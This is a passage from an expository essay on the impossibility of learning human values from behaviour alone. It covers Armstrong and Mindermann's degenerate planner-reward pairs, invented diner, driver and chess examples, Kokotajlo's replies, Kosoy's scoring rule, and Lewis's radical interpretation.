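*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* describes the three pairs as the claims that people are always fully rational, that they are always fully anti-rational, and that they have no preferences. All three pairs predict behaviour perfectly, but none is useful to software that is supposed to help. Software given the zero reward would have no reason to do anything. Given $R_\pi$, it would preserve the person's mistakes along with everything else, and given $-R_\pi$, it would stop her from doing whatever she would have done.

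### Why the degenerate pairs are short

To show that these pairs are short, Armstrong and Mindermann list six operations that a sensible programming language should be able to express briefly.

| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | a planner $p$ | the pair $(p, 0)$ |
| $f_2$ | a reward function $R$ | the pair $(p_g, R)$ |
| $f_3$ | a pair $(p, R)$ | the policy $p(R)$ |
| $f_4$ | a pair $(p, R)$ | the pair $(-p, -R)$ |
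| $f_5$ | a policy $\pi$ | the indifferent planner $p_\pi$ |
| $f_6$ | a policy $\pi$ | the reward function $R_\pi$ |

Here $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as if it were its negation, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$.

A short chain of these operations turns any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy ($f_3$). Combining a planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy ($f_5$) with the zero reward ($f_1$) gives $(p_\pi, 0)$. Using $f_6$ and $f_2$ after $f_3$ instead gives $(p_g, R_\pi)$, and then applying $f_4$ gives $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. The chains are the same for every person and every policy.

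Let $K_L(p,R)$ be the description length of a pair in language $L$. Armstrong and Mindermann call $L$ a $c$-reasonable language if

$$K_L(F(p,R)) - K_L(p,R) \le c$$

for every pair $(p,R)$, where $F$ can be any of the three chains or $f_4$ alone. In other words, none of these transformations ever lengthens a description by more than $c$ bits. Every general-purpose language meets this condition for some $c$, because each transformation is a fixed program with a fixed length. The condition therefore has force only when $c$ is small. Armstrong and Mindermann do not set a limit: a language is reasonable if its $c$ feels intuitively low enough.

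Proposition 7 is that in such a language all three degenerate pairs are among the shortest compatible pairs. The proof applies each chain to the shortest compatible pair. This produces the three degenerate pairs, each at most $c$ bits longer than the starting pair, so all three are within $c$ bits of the minimum.

Being within $c$ bits of the minimum does not make a pair probable. In Python, the twelve characters `lambda R: pi` are enough to turn a policy into a planner that ignores its input. That is 96 bits, which is small compared with a full description of how a person behaves. But under a simplicity prior, a pair that is 96 bits longer than another has a prior probability $2^{96}$ times lower. If the shortest pair were a good one, the degenerate pairs could be close to it in length and still have a negligible probability.

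### A pair and its negation

Proposition 8 concerns every compatible pair, including the intended one. If $(p, R)$ produces the person's policy, so does $(-p, -R)$, because the two negations cancel: $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. The negated pair has the opposite reward function, and in a $c$-reasonable language the two lengths differ by at most $c$ bits:

$$|K_L(-p,-R) - K_L(p,R)| \le c.$$

$f_4$ adds at most $c$ bits to a pair, and applying it twice restores the original pair. It therefore cannot remove more than $c$ bits, because the second application would then have to add more than $c$ bits to restore the original.

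Negating a pair can make it shorter, even though negation seems to add minus signs. Negating a pair twice gives back the original, so if negation always added length, the pair would be longer than itself. Which pairs get shorter depends on the language used to write them.

### A diner in eight situations

The next example illustrates the propositions. Its diner, language and arithmetic are all invented, and none of them come from Armstrong and Mindermann.

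The diner eats lunch or dinner, alone or with friends, and either orders ahead or chooses at the counter, which makes eight kinds of meal. She picks salad whenever she orders ahead and cake whenever she chooses at the counter.

The language has eight symbols, so each one costs 3 bits:

- `c` is 1 at the counter and 0 when she orders ahead.
- `a` is 1 for cake and 0 for salad.
- `R` is the reward function that the planner receives.
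- `0` is zero.
- `-` reverses the sign of the expression that follows.
- `+` adds the next two expressions.
- `=` is 1 if the next two expressions are equal and 0 if they differ.
- `M` returns the dish for which the next expression is highest.

She takes salad if the planner's output is 0 and cake if it is positive. The time of day and the company have no symbols because neither affects her choice. A list of her choices would need eight entries, but written as a rule, her whole policy is the single symbol `c`.

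Suppose an assistant can decide both what she eats and whether she orders ahead. The last column shows what it would do if it were certain of each reading.

| Reading | Planner | Reward | Symbols | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She follows a fixed routine and wants nothing | `c` | `0` | 2 | Anything at all |
| She wants to obey her routine | `M R` | `= a c` | 5 | Salad ahead or cake at the counter |
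| She is rational, and her tastes change at the counter | `M R` | `+ c = a c` | 7 | Always takes her to the counter for cake |
| She wants to eat healthily but gives in at the counter | `+ c M R` | `- a` | 6 | Always gives her salad |
| The negation of the healthy reading | `+ c M - R` | `a` | 6 | Always gives her cake |

Under the healthy reading, cake has a reward of −1 and salad 0. When she orders ahead, `M R` selects salad, the better dish. At the counter, `c` adds 1 to the planner's output, so she takes cake regardless of her preferences. Under the negation, she likes cake but always picks the dish she likes less when she orders ahead. If her tastes instead depend on where she orders, salad is worth 1 to her everywhere, while cake is worth 2 at the counter and 0 elsewhere.

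The fixed routine takes one symbol more than the policy itself, and obedience takes four more. The double negation of obedience, with planner `M - R` and reward `- = a c`, takes six more. These additions would be just as small if her policy needed a million symbols instead of one, so Proposition 7 holds for people with complicated habits.

If these were the only five readings, a simplicity prior would give the fixed routine a probability of 99.75%, and the healthy reading and its negation about 1 in 4,100 each. But the fixed routine has no effect on what the assistant does, because its reward is zero everywhere, and the healthy reading and its negation cancel out. Of the remaining two, obedience is by far the more probable, but it scores salad ahead and cake at the counter equally. The changing-tastes reading, with a probability of about 3 in 100,000, breaks the tie in favor of cake at the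 counter, so the assistant would take her to the counter at every meal.

Now consider only the healthy reading and its negation. If the negation is $k$ bits longer, its weight is $2^{-k}$ times that of the healthy reading, and the expected reward is

$$\frac{1 - 2^{-k}}{1 + 2^{-k}}\, R,$$

where $R$ is the healthy reward. In the language above, $k$ is 0 and the expected reward of every dish is zero. If the negation cost 3 more bits, its weight would be 1/8, and the expected reward would be $(7/8)/(9/8)$, or 7/9 of the intended one. An assistant that only had to choose between dishes would then always choose salad, as if it were certain, since 7/9 of a reward ranks the dishes in the same order as the whole reward. The discount would matter only if the assistant had to weigh her meal against something else. It would not spend 0.8 to get her a salad instead of cake, for example, because it would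 expect a gain of only 0.78.

If the negation were 3 bits shorter than the intended reading, the expected reward would be −7/9 of the intended one, and the assistant would always choose cake. A language needn't be contrived for this to happen. Much optimisation software minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward, so suppose we replace `M` with `m`, which returns the lowest-scoring dish. The healthy reading then needs seven symbols, with the planner `+ c m - R` and the reward `- a`, while its negation needs only five, with `+ c m R` and `a`. The negation is now 6 bits shorter, and the expected reward is −63/65 of the intended one. The diner's behaviour hasn't changed, and observing more of her meals can't correct the sign.

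Proposition 8 limits the difference in length to $c$ bits, which may be much more than 3. If the negation were 20 bits longer, it would have a probability of about one in a million and would hardly matter. But the proposition gives no reason to expect the negation to be longer.

### Penalties other than length

Description length ignores running time, which may seem to favor the degenerate pairs. To find the greedy choice under $R_\pi$, a program has to evaluate the reward of every available action, and each evaluation runs the person's whole policy. With 100 actions, the obedience pair takes about 100 times as much computation as the policy alone. Perhaps the pair would rank lower if running time were penalized.

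In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two penalties of this kind. For a planner program $\alpha_p$ and a reward program $\alpha_R$, with lengths $l$ and a joint running time of $t$, these are

$$Kt = \min\,[\,l(\alpha_p) + l(\alpha_R) + \log t\,], \qquad KT = \min\,[\,l(\alpha_p) + l(\alpha_R) + t\,].$$

The indifferent planner remains simple under both $Kt$ and $KT$, since it ignores the reward and takes no longer than the policy. For the obedience pair, $Kt$ adds only the logarithm of the extra work, which is less than 7 bits for 100 actions. $KT$ adds the whole running time, but a planner that receives the reward function's source code can avoid most of it. The planner checks whether the code has the form "return 1 if the action matches this policy, and 0 otherwise". If so, it runs the policy once and returns the answer; if not, it searches through the actions as usual. This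 planner gives the same output as the greedy planner for every reward, but on $R_\pi$ it takes hardly longer than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the same method works for the double negation.

Penalising the length of only one part of the planner-reward pair makes the problem worse. If only the reward function's length counts, the zero reward scores best. If only the planner's length counts, the greedy planner is among those that score best, and the reward function can encode the policy without penalty.

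Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would rule out all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a simple rule could split the situations into two groups, and one could then copy the policy into the planner for one group and into the reward for the other. For instance, the diner might follow a fixed routine at lunch and want to obey her routine at dinner. This hybrid may not be the shortest pair that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to think the intended pair is shorter. They add that most such suggestions they have heard come from a desire to get around the result, not from a principled account of planners and rewards.

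A reader of Armstrong's essay proposed two other tests: the planner should be quick to run, and it should be much better than chance at achieving the reward. The reader then noticed that these tests tend to select simple subgoals that are useful for many purposes, such as maximising entropy. Armstrong replied to another reader that a single bit of information is enough to exclude a particular bad reward, but that a great many of the remaining rewards will be simpler than the right one, and excluding them all amounts to writing the right reward by hand. This reply assumes that the right reward is far down a list ordered from simplest to most complex.

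Rohin Shah, who included Armstrong's essay in a series on value learning, warned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thought it was suggestive for other kinds of regularisation but not clearly applicable to them. We can check several of the penalties that engineers use directly. The sum of the absolute rewards, the number of switches between rewards and the rank of the reward matrix all stay the same if every reward changes sign, and all three are at their minimum when the reward is zero everywhere. These penalties are useful in the methods that rely on them because the engineer has fixed the planner in advance. If the learner could choose the planner as well, the penalties would not distinguish a person's wants from their opposites.

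### The unproved step

Armstrong and Mindermann's propositions do not establish how long the intended pair is. It could be the shortest compatible pair. The degenerate pairs would then be up to $c$ bits longer, the negation of the intended pair could not be shorter, and a learner with a simplicity prior would rank the intended pair first. Critics of the paper base their reply on this possibility. To exclude it, Armstrong and Mindermann need Conjecture 9, which states that the intended pair is far from the shortest. They offer three arguments for it.

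One argument for the conjecture is that human rationality is complicated. Psychologists have recorded hundreds of biases, and people also forget things, hold false beliefs and plan only a few steps ahead. The intended planner has to include all of this, and the reward function paired with it has to cover everything a person cares about. But the person's policy is complicated too, so the argument supports the conjecture only if some of the planner's detail is unnecessary for producing the policy.

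Their most developed argument is that the intended pair contains information that the policy lacks. People who have just seen a high number tend to offer more money for the same goods, and most of us would call that a mistake. People also offer more for chocolate that tastes better, and we call that a preference. A policy records only how much they offer in each case. The intended pair must also record which of the two is an error, and make the same distinction for everything else people do.

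The 2018 version of the paper makes this precise by measuring how far each action falls short of the best immediate reward:

$$B(p,R)(s) = R(s, \pi(s)) - \max_a R(s,a).$$

In every state, $B$ is 0 for the fixed routine and for obedience, and −1 for the double negation of obedience, so a few symbols are enough to describe it in each case. For the intended pair, Armstrong and Mindermann expect $B$ to vary from state to state in a complicated way, partly because of biases and partly because even a perfect planner sometimes gives up an immediate reward for a later one.

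From this they derive a conditional theorem. Let $C$ be an upper bound on the number of bits that each basic programming step adds to a program. Suppose that describing both the policy and the intended pair's $B$ takes more than $5C$ bits beyond describing the policy alone. A program that contains the intended pair can compute both the policy and $B$ with at most $C$ extra bits, so the intended pair must be more than $4C$ bits longer than the policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs is at most $4C$ bits longer than the policy, so the intended pair is longer than all of them.

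The theorem depends on there being no simple way to get from the policy to $B$, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that finding one would undermine it. There is one for the invented diner. Under the healthy reading, her shortfall is 1 at the counter and 0 elsewhere, so $B$ is just `- c`, the policy with a minus sign in front. This works because her only bias shows up exactly where her behaviour changes. It's hard to believe that all of a real person's errors line up this closely with her behaviour, but that is a judgement about people that the theorem doesn't establish.

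The reviewer who had objected to the regret bound also criticised this assumption, saying that the paper had not justified it, that the factor of 5 seemed chosen to make the proof work, and that $C$ might be large because one constant has to cover several different costs. After Armstrong and Mindermann responded, the reviewer found their explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. In the published paper, the claim about the intended pair is a conjecture.

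The paper's remaining argument is that philosophers and economists have tried for years to separate what people want from the mistakes they make, and nobody has produced a simple algorithm that does it. This is only weak evidence that no such algorithm exists, because a short program may be very hard to discover. Another reviewer complained that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on people. An experiment could show how well a particular pair predicts what people do, but it could not rule out a shorter pair that predicts it equally well.

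## The case that simplicity may be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher best known for forecasting AI progress, accepts most of what Armstrong and Mindermann prove but thinks their arguments for Conjecture 9 fail. The opposing view, which he calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the person's policy. If this is true, a learner that looks for the shortest pair will learn what people want without further help.

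### How the intended pair could come first

Proposition 7 is consistent with this. If the shortest program for the person's policy runs the intended planner on the intended reward, every degenerate pair must contain that program plus a few more instructions. A learner that searches pairs from shortest to longest then reaches the intended pair first.

Suppose a driver lives in a town of 4,096 junctions with four exits each. She always takes the quickest way home, except that she won't cross a certain bridge. A table listing her turn at every junction takes 8,192 bits. A program that finds quick routes might take 1,000 bits, the name of her home junction 12, and an instruction to avoid the bridge 22, so 1,034 bits generate all her turns. If no shorter program does, the fixed-routine reading needs those 1,034 bits and perhaps 20 more for the planner that ignores its input. A simplicity prior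 then favors the reading on which she wants to get home, by about a million to one.

The same prior doesn't determine why she avoids the bridge. The description is about the same length whether the 22-bit instruction goes in the planner, as an irrational fear, or in the reward, as a dislike. The hypothesis holds only if the version people would accept is the shorter one. That version must also be several bits shorter than its negation, because a near tie would leave the sign of the reward uncertain.

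The hypothesis fails for the diner who eats cake at the counter, because one symbol is enough to generate her whole policy, while the interpretation that she wants to eat healthily takes six. The hypothesis can be true of real people only if no such shorter description generates their policies.

### Answers to the arguments for Conjecture 9

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that human rationality is complicated. Kokotajlo replies that a person's policy comes from a huge, messy neural network in an extremely varied environment, so we should expect every way of generating it to be long. The laws of physics would also take at least a page of code, yet few people conclude that we can't find them with Occam's razor.

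They also argued that the intended pair contains information that the policy lacks. According to Kokotajlo, this is true of every way of generating the policy, including the shortest. Extra information doesn't have to add length. For example, $7^{1000}$ has 846 digits when written out, but a Python programmer can write it in seven characters as `7**1000`, which also specifies a base and an exponent that the digits do not. The extra information may be arbitrary, though, since `49**500` gives the same number in seven characters with a different base and exponent.

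The remaining argument against relying on simplicity was that nobody has found a simple algorithm for separating wants from mistakes. But physicists haven't found all the laws of physics either, and they don't test every combination of laws and initial conditions from shortest to longest. Many people still believe that such a search would find the true laws, given enough data and computing power.

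### The parallel with physics

Kokotajlo objects more broadly that the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally well to physics. Let $C$ be the initial conditions of the universe, $L$ its laws and $E$ everything that ever happens, so that $L(C) = E$. One degenerate split has empty initial conditions and a single law that $E$ happens. Another puts all of $E$ into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are almost as short as the shortest split, because their descriptions can use that split to generate $E$.

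Physics has a version of Proposition 8. If we reverse the sign of every electric charge and every electromagnetic field, the equations of electromagnetism keep their form and predict the same motions. Physicists can't use simplicity to determine whether electrons are "really" negative, and they don't need to settle that question.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that we have more evidence about physical laws than about a person's planner. Laws map each state of the world to the next, so history gives us an enormous number of inputs and outputs for the same laws. Requiring one law to fit them all rules out the law about the void. A planner maps a whole reward function to a whole policy, so each person gives us only one output, and we never observe the input.

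Armstrong objects that physicists and people who study values need different things from a theory. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations would put it. No observation can favour one theory over the other. Einstein's theory is preferable by Occam's razor, but the angel theory is just as good for making predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict identical behaviour, but a machine that maximises one may act very differently from one that maximises the other.

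A commenter on Armstrong's essay gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. They might prefer not to but be unable to wake up without it, in which case a helpful machine would wean them off coffee. But the same person would probably enjoy heroin and want more after trying it, so another machine might conclude that they want heroin and are making a mistake by not taking it. Each account comes with its own model of human irrationality, and both can fit everything the person does.

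The physics case has an exception, which also came up in the discussion of Armstrong's essay. Someone who cares about angels may act differently depending on which theory they believe. The two theories are interchangeable for the rest of us only because our values don't depend on the difference.

Kokotajlo replies that scientists need the right split too, because they ask what would have happened under other conditions. Suppose we want to know whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. Under the theory with the void, we change the initial conditions, keep the law that $E$ happens, and conclude that posting the codes would have been harmless. Another commenter answers that a good enough predictor can handle such questions without a split. We could add a video of someone posting the codes to everything observed so far, then have it predict what comes next.

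That answer works for questions about events. A person's policy covers what she would do even in situations that never arise, so every what-if question about her behaviour has an answer before anyone chooses a planner and a reward. Those answers are the same for a planner-reward pair and its negation. Armstrong is therefore right that the choice matters more for preferences than for physics. But his point concerns the consequences of choosing wrongly, and a learner with a simplicity prior will choose correctly if the intended pair is the shortest by a wide margin. Armstrong's essay also assumes that the simplest explanation of human behaviour is that people are always fully rational, which Kokotajlo disputes.

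### Whether information about biases costs extra

In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong relied mainly on the bias function $B$, which records how far each of a person's actions falls short of the best immediate reward. He compared it to a picture in a compressed file. Even with the best possible compression, a file that holds one picture and a second, detailed picture largely unrelated to it must be larger than a file that holds only the first. The first picture stands for the policy and the second for $B$, which is nearly blank for the degenerate pairs.

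Kokotajlo answered that this assumes the conclusion. The added picture takes up space only if it is largely unrelated to the shared one. If the shortest program for the policy runs the intended planner on the intended reward, deriving $B$ from that program takes almost no extra information.

Their disagreement comes down to the size of one quantity. Let $q$ be the shortest program for the policy $\pi$. Up to a constant,

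$$K(\pi, B) = K(\pi) + K(B \mid q),$$

where the last term is the number of further bits needed to produce $B$ from $q$. Armstrong expects it to be large. Under the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis it is close to zero. Neither of them has a proof.

Armstrong takes the failure to find a simple way of getting $B$ from the policy as evidence that there is none. But "find the shortest program that generates this policy, then read off its planner and reward" is a short instruction, and nobody can carry it out. People would therefore have failed to find $B$ this way even if the hypothesis were true.

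He also warns against trusting the feeling that the intended pair is simple. People can tell wants from mistakes with little effort because they have a theory of mind, which they can't easily switch off and which would be very hard to write as code. Kokotajlo agrees that the pair is complex without a theory of mind, but says it could still be the shortest way to produce the policy.

### Rivals of similar length

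One commenter argued that if $N$ possible splits are about as long as the right one, the chance that the right one is the shortest is roughly $1/N$, which is almost zero. Kokotajlo replied that splits of about the same length can still differ slightly in length. We can always add a pointless twist to a theory, but the result is slightly longer than the original. If such variants were a problem, Occam's razor would fail everywhere.

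His reply covers rivals that contain the intended pair, but not rivals that generate the behaviour in some unrelated way. The commenter would be "astonished" if a reward in people's heads drove what they do.

A standard theorem by Leonid Levin limits how many rivals there can be at each length. If very many programs of one length produce the same output, some shorter program produces it too. Suppose the constants in the theorem add up to 10 bits. Then at most about a thousand pairs can tie for the shortest, and at most about a billion can be within 20 bits of it. All the compatible pairs together have at most about a thousand times the weight of the shortest one, so if the intended pair is the shortest, its probability is at least about one in a thousand, however many rivals exist. In that case, a learner that acts on the single shortest pair would get the right answer, but one that averages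 over all the pairs might still give most of its weight to wrong ones.

### Why Kokotajlo doubts the hypothesis

Kokotajlo suspects that his hypothesis is false, at least for a prior that counts only program length. He imagines a universe with fairly simple laws whose inhabitants simulate many other universes, including ours, and write out his policy in giant flaming letters. A very short program could generate his behaviour by running their universe and copying the letters, with no planner or reward in it.

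Our own universe may provide a less exotic shortcut. About 330 bits are enough to pick out one cubic metre and one second from the observable universe and its history. If short laws and simple initial conditions determine everything, a program could run them until a particular person appears and record what she does. It would need further instructions to put her in situations that never occurred. If physics involves chance, the program would also have to list the outcomes of chance events, which could make it enormous. Without that list, the program might be much shorter than any description of her mind.

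Such programs take extremely long to run, so Kokotajlo suggests a prior that also favours speed, which he thinks suits finite minds better anyway. A mild penalty might not be enough. $Kt$ adds only the logarithm of the running time, so a simulation of $10^{120}$ steps adds about 400 bits, though $KT$ would exclude it. Armstrong pointed to his result that the degenerate pairs stay short under such penalties, but Kokotajlo replied that the intended pair might still rank first, since it could be the best combination of short and fast.

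His other doubt is harder to resolve with a better prior. He expects future theories of the brain to explain behaviour with new concepts, so that the shortest account of a person has many components and doesn't divide neatly into a planner and a reward. People would have to debate which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on, and he thinks the answers may depend on philosophy. In that case, the intended pair would be the shortest account plus labels for its parts. The labels would take extra bits without improving any prediction, which is what Armstrong claims about $B$.

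### Scoring a reward by how well the agent pursues it

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, also thinks that behaviour can reveal goals. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she says that she argues the opposite of Armstrong and Mindermann on this point. Her proposal favours reward functions that are short and that the agent pursues unusually well. If we already know the agent's beliefs about its environment, a simplified version of the score is

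$$g(R) = \min\{K(\pi') : V_R(\pi') \ge V_R(\pi)\} - K(R).$$

The first term is the length of the shortest program that earns at least as much reward as the agent. The second is the length of the reward function. A high score means that a short reward function accounts for behaviour that no short program could match.

Consider a strong chess player whose policy takes 3,000 bits to describe. The numbers in the table are invented.

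| Reward function | Its length | Shortest program that does as well as she does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 200 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Lose | 205 | 5 | −200 |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Play exactly the moves she plays | 3,010 | 3,000 | −10 |
| Play any moves except hers | 3,015 | 5 | −3,010 |

All three degenerate rewards score zero or less. A reward for playing her exact moves fails because it is as long as the policy it explains. Kosoy rejects such rewards for the same reason. The reward "lose" fails because a program that resigns at once does better at losing than she does.

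The score therefore excludes negated rewards. This exclusion comes from the assumption that people are better than a trivial program at getting what they want, not from simplicity, since "lose" is nearly as short as "win". The pair in which she wants to lose and always aims at the opposite of what she wants still generates every move she makes, but Kosoy's method leaves it out because it doesn't allow for a planner that tries to fail. This assumption about rationality is much weaker than assuming that people always choose the best option.

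Another version of the proposal compares the agent with random policies instead of the shortest adequate program:

$$P(R) \propto \frac{2^{-K(R)}}{\Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\left[V_R(\pi') \ge V_R(\pi)\right]}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the distribution we draw the random policies from, and the denominator is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as the agent. A reader of a summary of the proposal noticed that the choice of $\xi$ matters a great deal. If $\xi$ favours short programs, the chance of copying the chess player exactly is about $2^{-3000}$, which roughly cancels the penalty for describing her moves. Suppose instead that $\xi$ picks every move at random, and her policy covers 10,000 positions with 32 legal moves each. The chance of copying her is then $2^{-50{,}000}$, and "play exactly the moves she plays" becomes by far the best explanation.

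Even with a sensible $\xi$, a bad habit can be scored as something she wants. Suppose she always brings her queen out too early and loses some games because of it. A reward of "win, with a large bonus for an early queen" might take 240 bits. To match her at this, a program has to bring its queen out early and still win as often as she does, which might take 1,100 bits. The score is 860, which is higher than the score for plain "win". *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes the stricter rule of finding the shortest utility function that makes the agent's actions optimal. Under that rule, every mistake has to be treated as part of what the agent wants.

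Kosoy partly answers this by attributing much human irrationality to limited computing power, limited information or noise. She also observes that people tend to change their behaviour once they learn it is irrational. The player's policy includes what she would do if a coach showed her that bringing her queen out early loses games. If she would give up the habit, she would stop collecting the bonus, and "win" could again rank higher. This doesn't help with habits that people keep after learning about them, such as smoking.

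Kosoy presumes that her method can identify a reward function perfectly only in the limit of unbounded agency. An agent in that limit already acts optimally and needs no help. For anyone else, mistakes in the inferred reward might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. She also conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two reward functions, the two must be essentially equivalent in the long run, but she later marked this version of the conjecture as false, though other versions might be true.

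### What would count as evidence

Nobody can confirm the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis by proving that a particular pair is the shortest, because description length is uncomputable. Refuting it conclusively is also hard. If someone found a shorter program with no planner or reward in it, a defender could reply that the intended pair has an even shorter description that nobody has discovered.

We can still compare the best models available. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers one way, which counts a decision as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision by assuming the agent is optimising that function. It would support the hypothesis if a short reward function predicted people's choices well in many settings, and models of the same total length without any reward did worse. Consistently better predictions from the models without rewards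 would count against it.

Predictions of behaviour can't show whether a policy has been split correctly into a planner and a reward, as with the driver and her bridge. Researchers would also have to estimate how many bits $B$ adds to the policy. They could ask people to label some actions as mistakes and others as wants, give a learning program the person's policy and some of the labels, and count how many labels it needs to predict the rest. If 200 yes-or-no labels were enough, $B$ would add at most 200 bits plus the length of the learning program. A program trained on human writing might need very few labels, but only because it already contained much of a human theory of mind, which would have to be counted in its length.

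If the intended pair were 200 bits longer than the policy, the hypothesis would be false, because a simplicity prior would favor a degenerate pair only 20 bits longer than the policy by $2^{180}$ to one. But people could easily supply 200 bits of information.

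## The case for adding assumptions about human rationality

If a learner that prefers short descriptions lacks a few hundred bits about which actions reflect wants and which are mistakes, one remedy is to supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this is necessary. They argue that the learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a want or an error, because nobody can deduce these from observed behaviour. Examples include the assumptions that people get what they want more often than chance and that what a person later regrets was probably a mistake.

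A weak assumption can rule out some absurd pairs without settling what a person wants. Suppose the learner assumes that people pick the option they prefer at least half the time. Then the invented diner, who picks salad when she orders ahead and cake at the counter, can't be someone who always does what she hates most. But she could still want to eat healthily or want cake, because either way she gets the dish she prefers at exactly half of her meals. The learner could decide between the two by making the stronger assumption that choices made in advance show what people want better than choices made in front of the food. Many people would accept this, but someone who thinks we are most ourselves when we act on impulse would assume the opposite, and no record of the diner's meals could show which of them is right.

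In everyday life, people agree on many assumptions about human rationality without stating them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We assume that she underestimated the work, not that she enjoys losing sleep over deadlines she then misses. But her behaviour would also fit a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

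### A guess about a fact or part of a definition?

If the student has a true reward function in the way that she has a blood type, then an assumption about her rationality is a guess about a hidden fact. The guess may be false, so an engineer should give it a probability and hedge against error. Under the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, the split between planner and reward is this kind of fact, and a long enough search would find it.

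Armstrong sees the split as a stance that an observer takes towards an agent. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. On this view, a normative assumption is part of what we mean by a person's values, so it can't be false. It can still be bad, for example if it counts as errors many things that people would defend after thinking them over. Engineers who disagree about a fact can look for evidence, but if they disagree about a definition, someone has to choose, and the person whose values are at stake has a strong claim to be consulted.

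In *Radical interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) considers a more general form of the problem. He imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system: the masses and charges of his particles, the fields around them, his physical history, and what would have happened had things gone differently. This is far more information than a policy contains. Lewis asks how these facts determine Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words, and proposes a set of constraints on any acceptable interpretation. A rationalisation principle requires that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl make sense of his behaviour as an attempt to get what he wants. A principle of charity requires, roughly, that they be the ones we would have had in his place, given his evidence and the basic values people share.

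Rationalisation alone allows two of the three degenerate pairs, since someone who wants nothing maximises her reward whatever she does, and so does someone who wants only to do whatever she does. Charity excludes both, because hardly anyone in her place would have such desires. The two principles can also conflict. The student who watches television before her exam maximises her reward on the leisure reading, so rationalisation favours it. On the procrastination reading she loses 0.2 a night, but she cares about her mark as much as most of us would, so charity may favour that one. An interpreter has to decide how much irrationality to accept in order to attribute more familiar desires to her.

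Lewis wants to know how the physical facts make it true that Karl desires one thing and not another, rather than how we could find out what Karl desires. Charity is part of his answer. So charity could belong to the definition of a desire while there is still a fact about what Karl desires, just as people chose how long an hour is, but whether an exam lasted two hours is a matter of fact. Lewis was also confident that the right constraints would leave little open. He thought that if someone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but different solutions, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He could have said the same about Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, which use very few constraints.

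The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the opposing view, that no single interpretation of what a person means and believes is uniquely correct, from W. V. Quine through Donald Davidson. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects to the principles themselves, arguing that any behaviour Karl could produce may confirm both trivially, in which case they add nothing of substance to the physical data. This is a fair criticism of the principles as a theory that predicts behaviour, but a machine that has to help Karl still needs them, or something like them, to choose among pairs that predict the same behaviour.

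Charity also depends on who is interpreting. An interpreter who has never fasted for religious reasons might mistake a month of skipped lunches for bad planning. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had stated his problem in "an unduly individualistic way", as though Karl were the only one of his kind. This suggests that if many people share a planner, or one person uses the same planner for many tasks, a learner could benefit from comparing the planner's outputs.

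### Writing biases into the model

Evans and colleagues built two kinds of human error, temptation and false belief, into a Bayesian model. Every agent in it is noisily rational, and a low value of a parameter $\alpha$ means a lot of noise. For an agent that knows the state of the world, the expected utility of an action $a$ in state $s$, considered at a delay of $d$ steps, is

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big].$$

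The fraction makes later rewards count for less, and $k$ sets how much less. This is called hyperbolic discounting, and it leads people to reverse their preferences. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, the agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth 55 today. Thirty days earlier, the same two payments were worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the agent planned to wait for the larger one.

The model includes two types of discounter, which differ in how they predict their own next action $a'$. A Naive agent expects its future self to weigh options as it does now. A Sophisticated agent knows that its future self will again discount from a delay of zero, so it plans to avoid temptation.

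Suppose doughnuts are worth 5 to Alice and are four steps away. The vegetarian café is worth 10, but she feels the benefit only after seven steps, and the shortest route there passes the doughnut shop. With $k = 1$, the doughnuts are worth $5/5 = 1$ from where she starts and the café is worth $10/8 = 1.25$, so she sets out for the café. At the doughnut shop's door, the doughnuts are worth 5 and the café, now three steps away, is worth only $10/4 = 2.5$. If she is Naive, she eats doughnuts. If she is Sophisticated and can avoid the shop with a one-step detour, she takes it, because from the start the café is still worth $10/9 \approx 1.11$, more than the doughnuts.

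To infer Alice's values from her path, the learner considers every combination of utilities, beliefs, discounter type, $k$ and $\alpha$ within fixed ranges, gives them all equal prior weight, and updates on the path. Suppose Alice heads for the café but ends up with doughnuts. If the learner is given that she is Naive with $k = 1$ and little noise, it infers that the café is worth between 8 and 20 to her. She would have gone straight for the doughnuts if the café were worth less, and walked past them if it were worth more. Her path is therefore evidence that she values the café more than the doughnuts, even though she chose the doughnuts.

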